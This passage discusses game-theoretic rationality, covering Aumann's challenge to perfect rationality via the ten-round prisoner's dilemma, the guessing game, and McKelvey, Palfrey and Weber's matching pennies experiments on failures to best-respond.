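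Of Aumann's arguments, only the fifth challenges the ideal of perfect rationality itself. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, perfectly rational players earn only half as much as two people who cooperate throughout. A defender of the ideal can reply that defection is still the best choice for anyone who knows the other player will defect. But that belief is questionable, since people who play this game usually cooperate at first. The equilibrium guess of 0 in the guessing game depends on a similarly questionable belief about the other players, and it would have lost.

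Departing from equilibrium in a game is often not a mistake, because equilibrium play is only sure to be a best response if the others play it too. Failing to best-respond is easier to criticise, at least when the calculation is short. In McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's matching pennies sessions, Row players who had noticed how seldom Column chose Left could easily have worked out that Top was better. If they still chose Bottom, the effort of thinking is a poor excuse.
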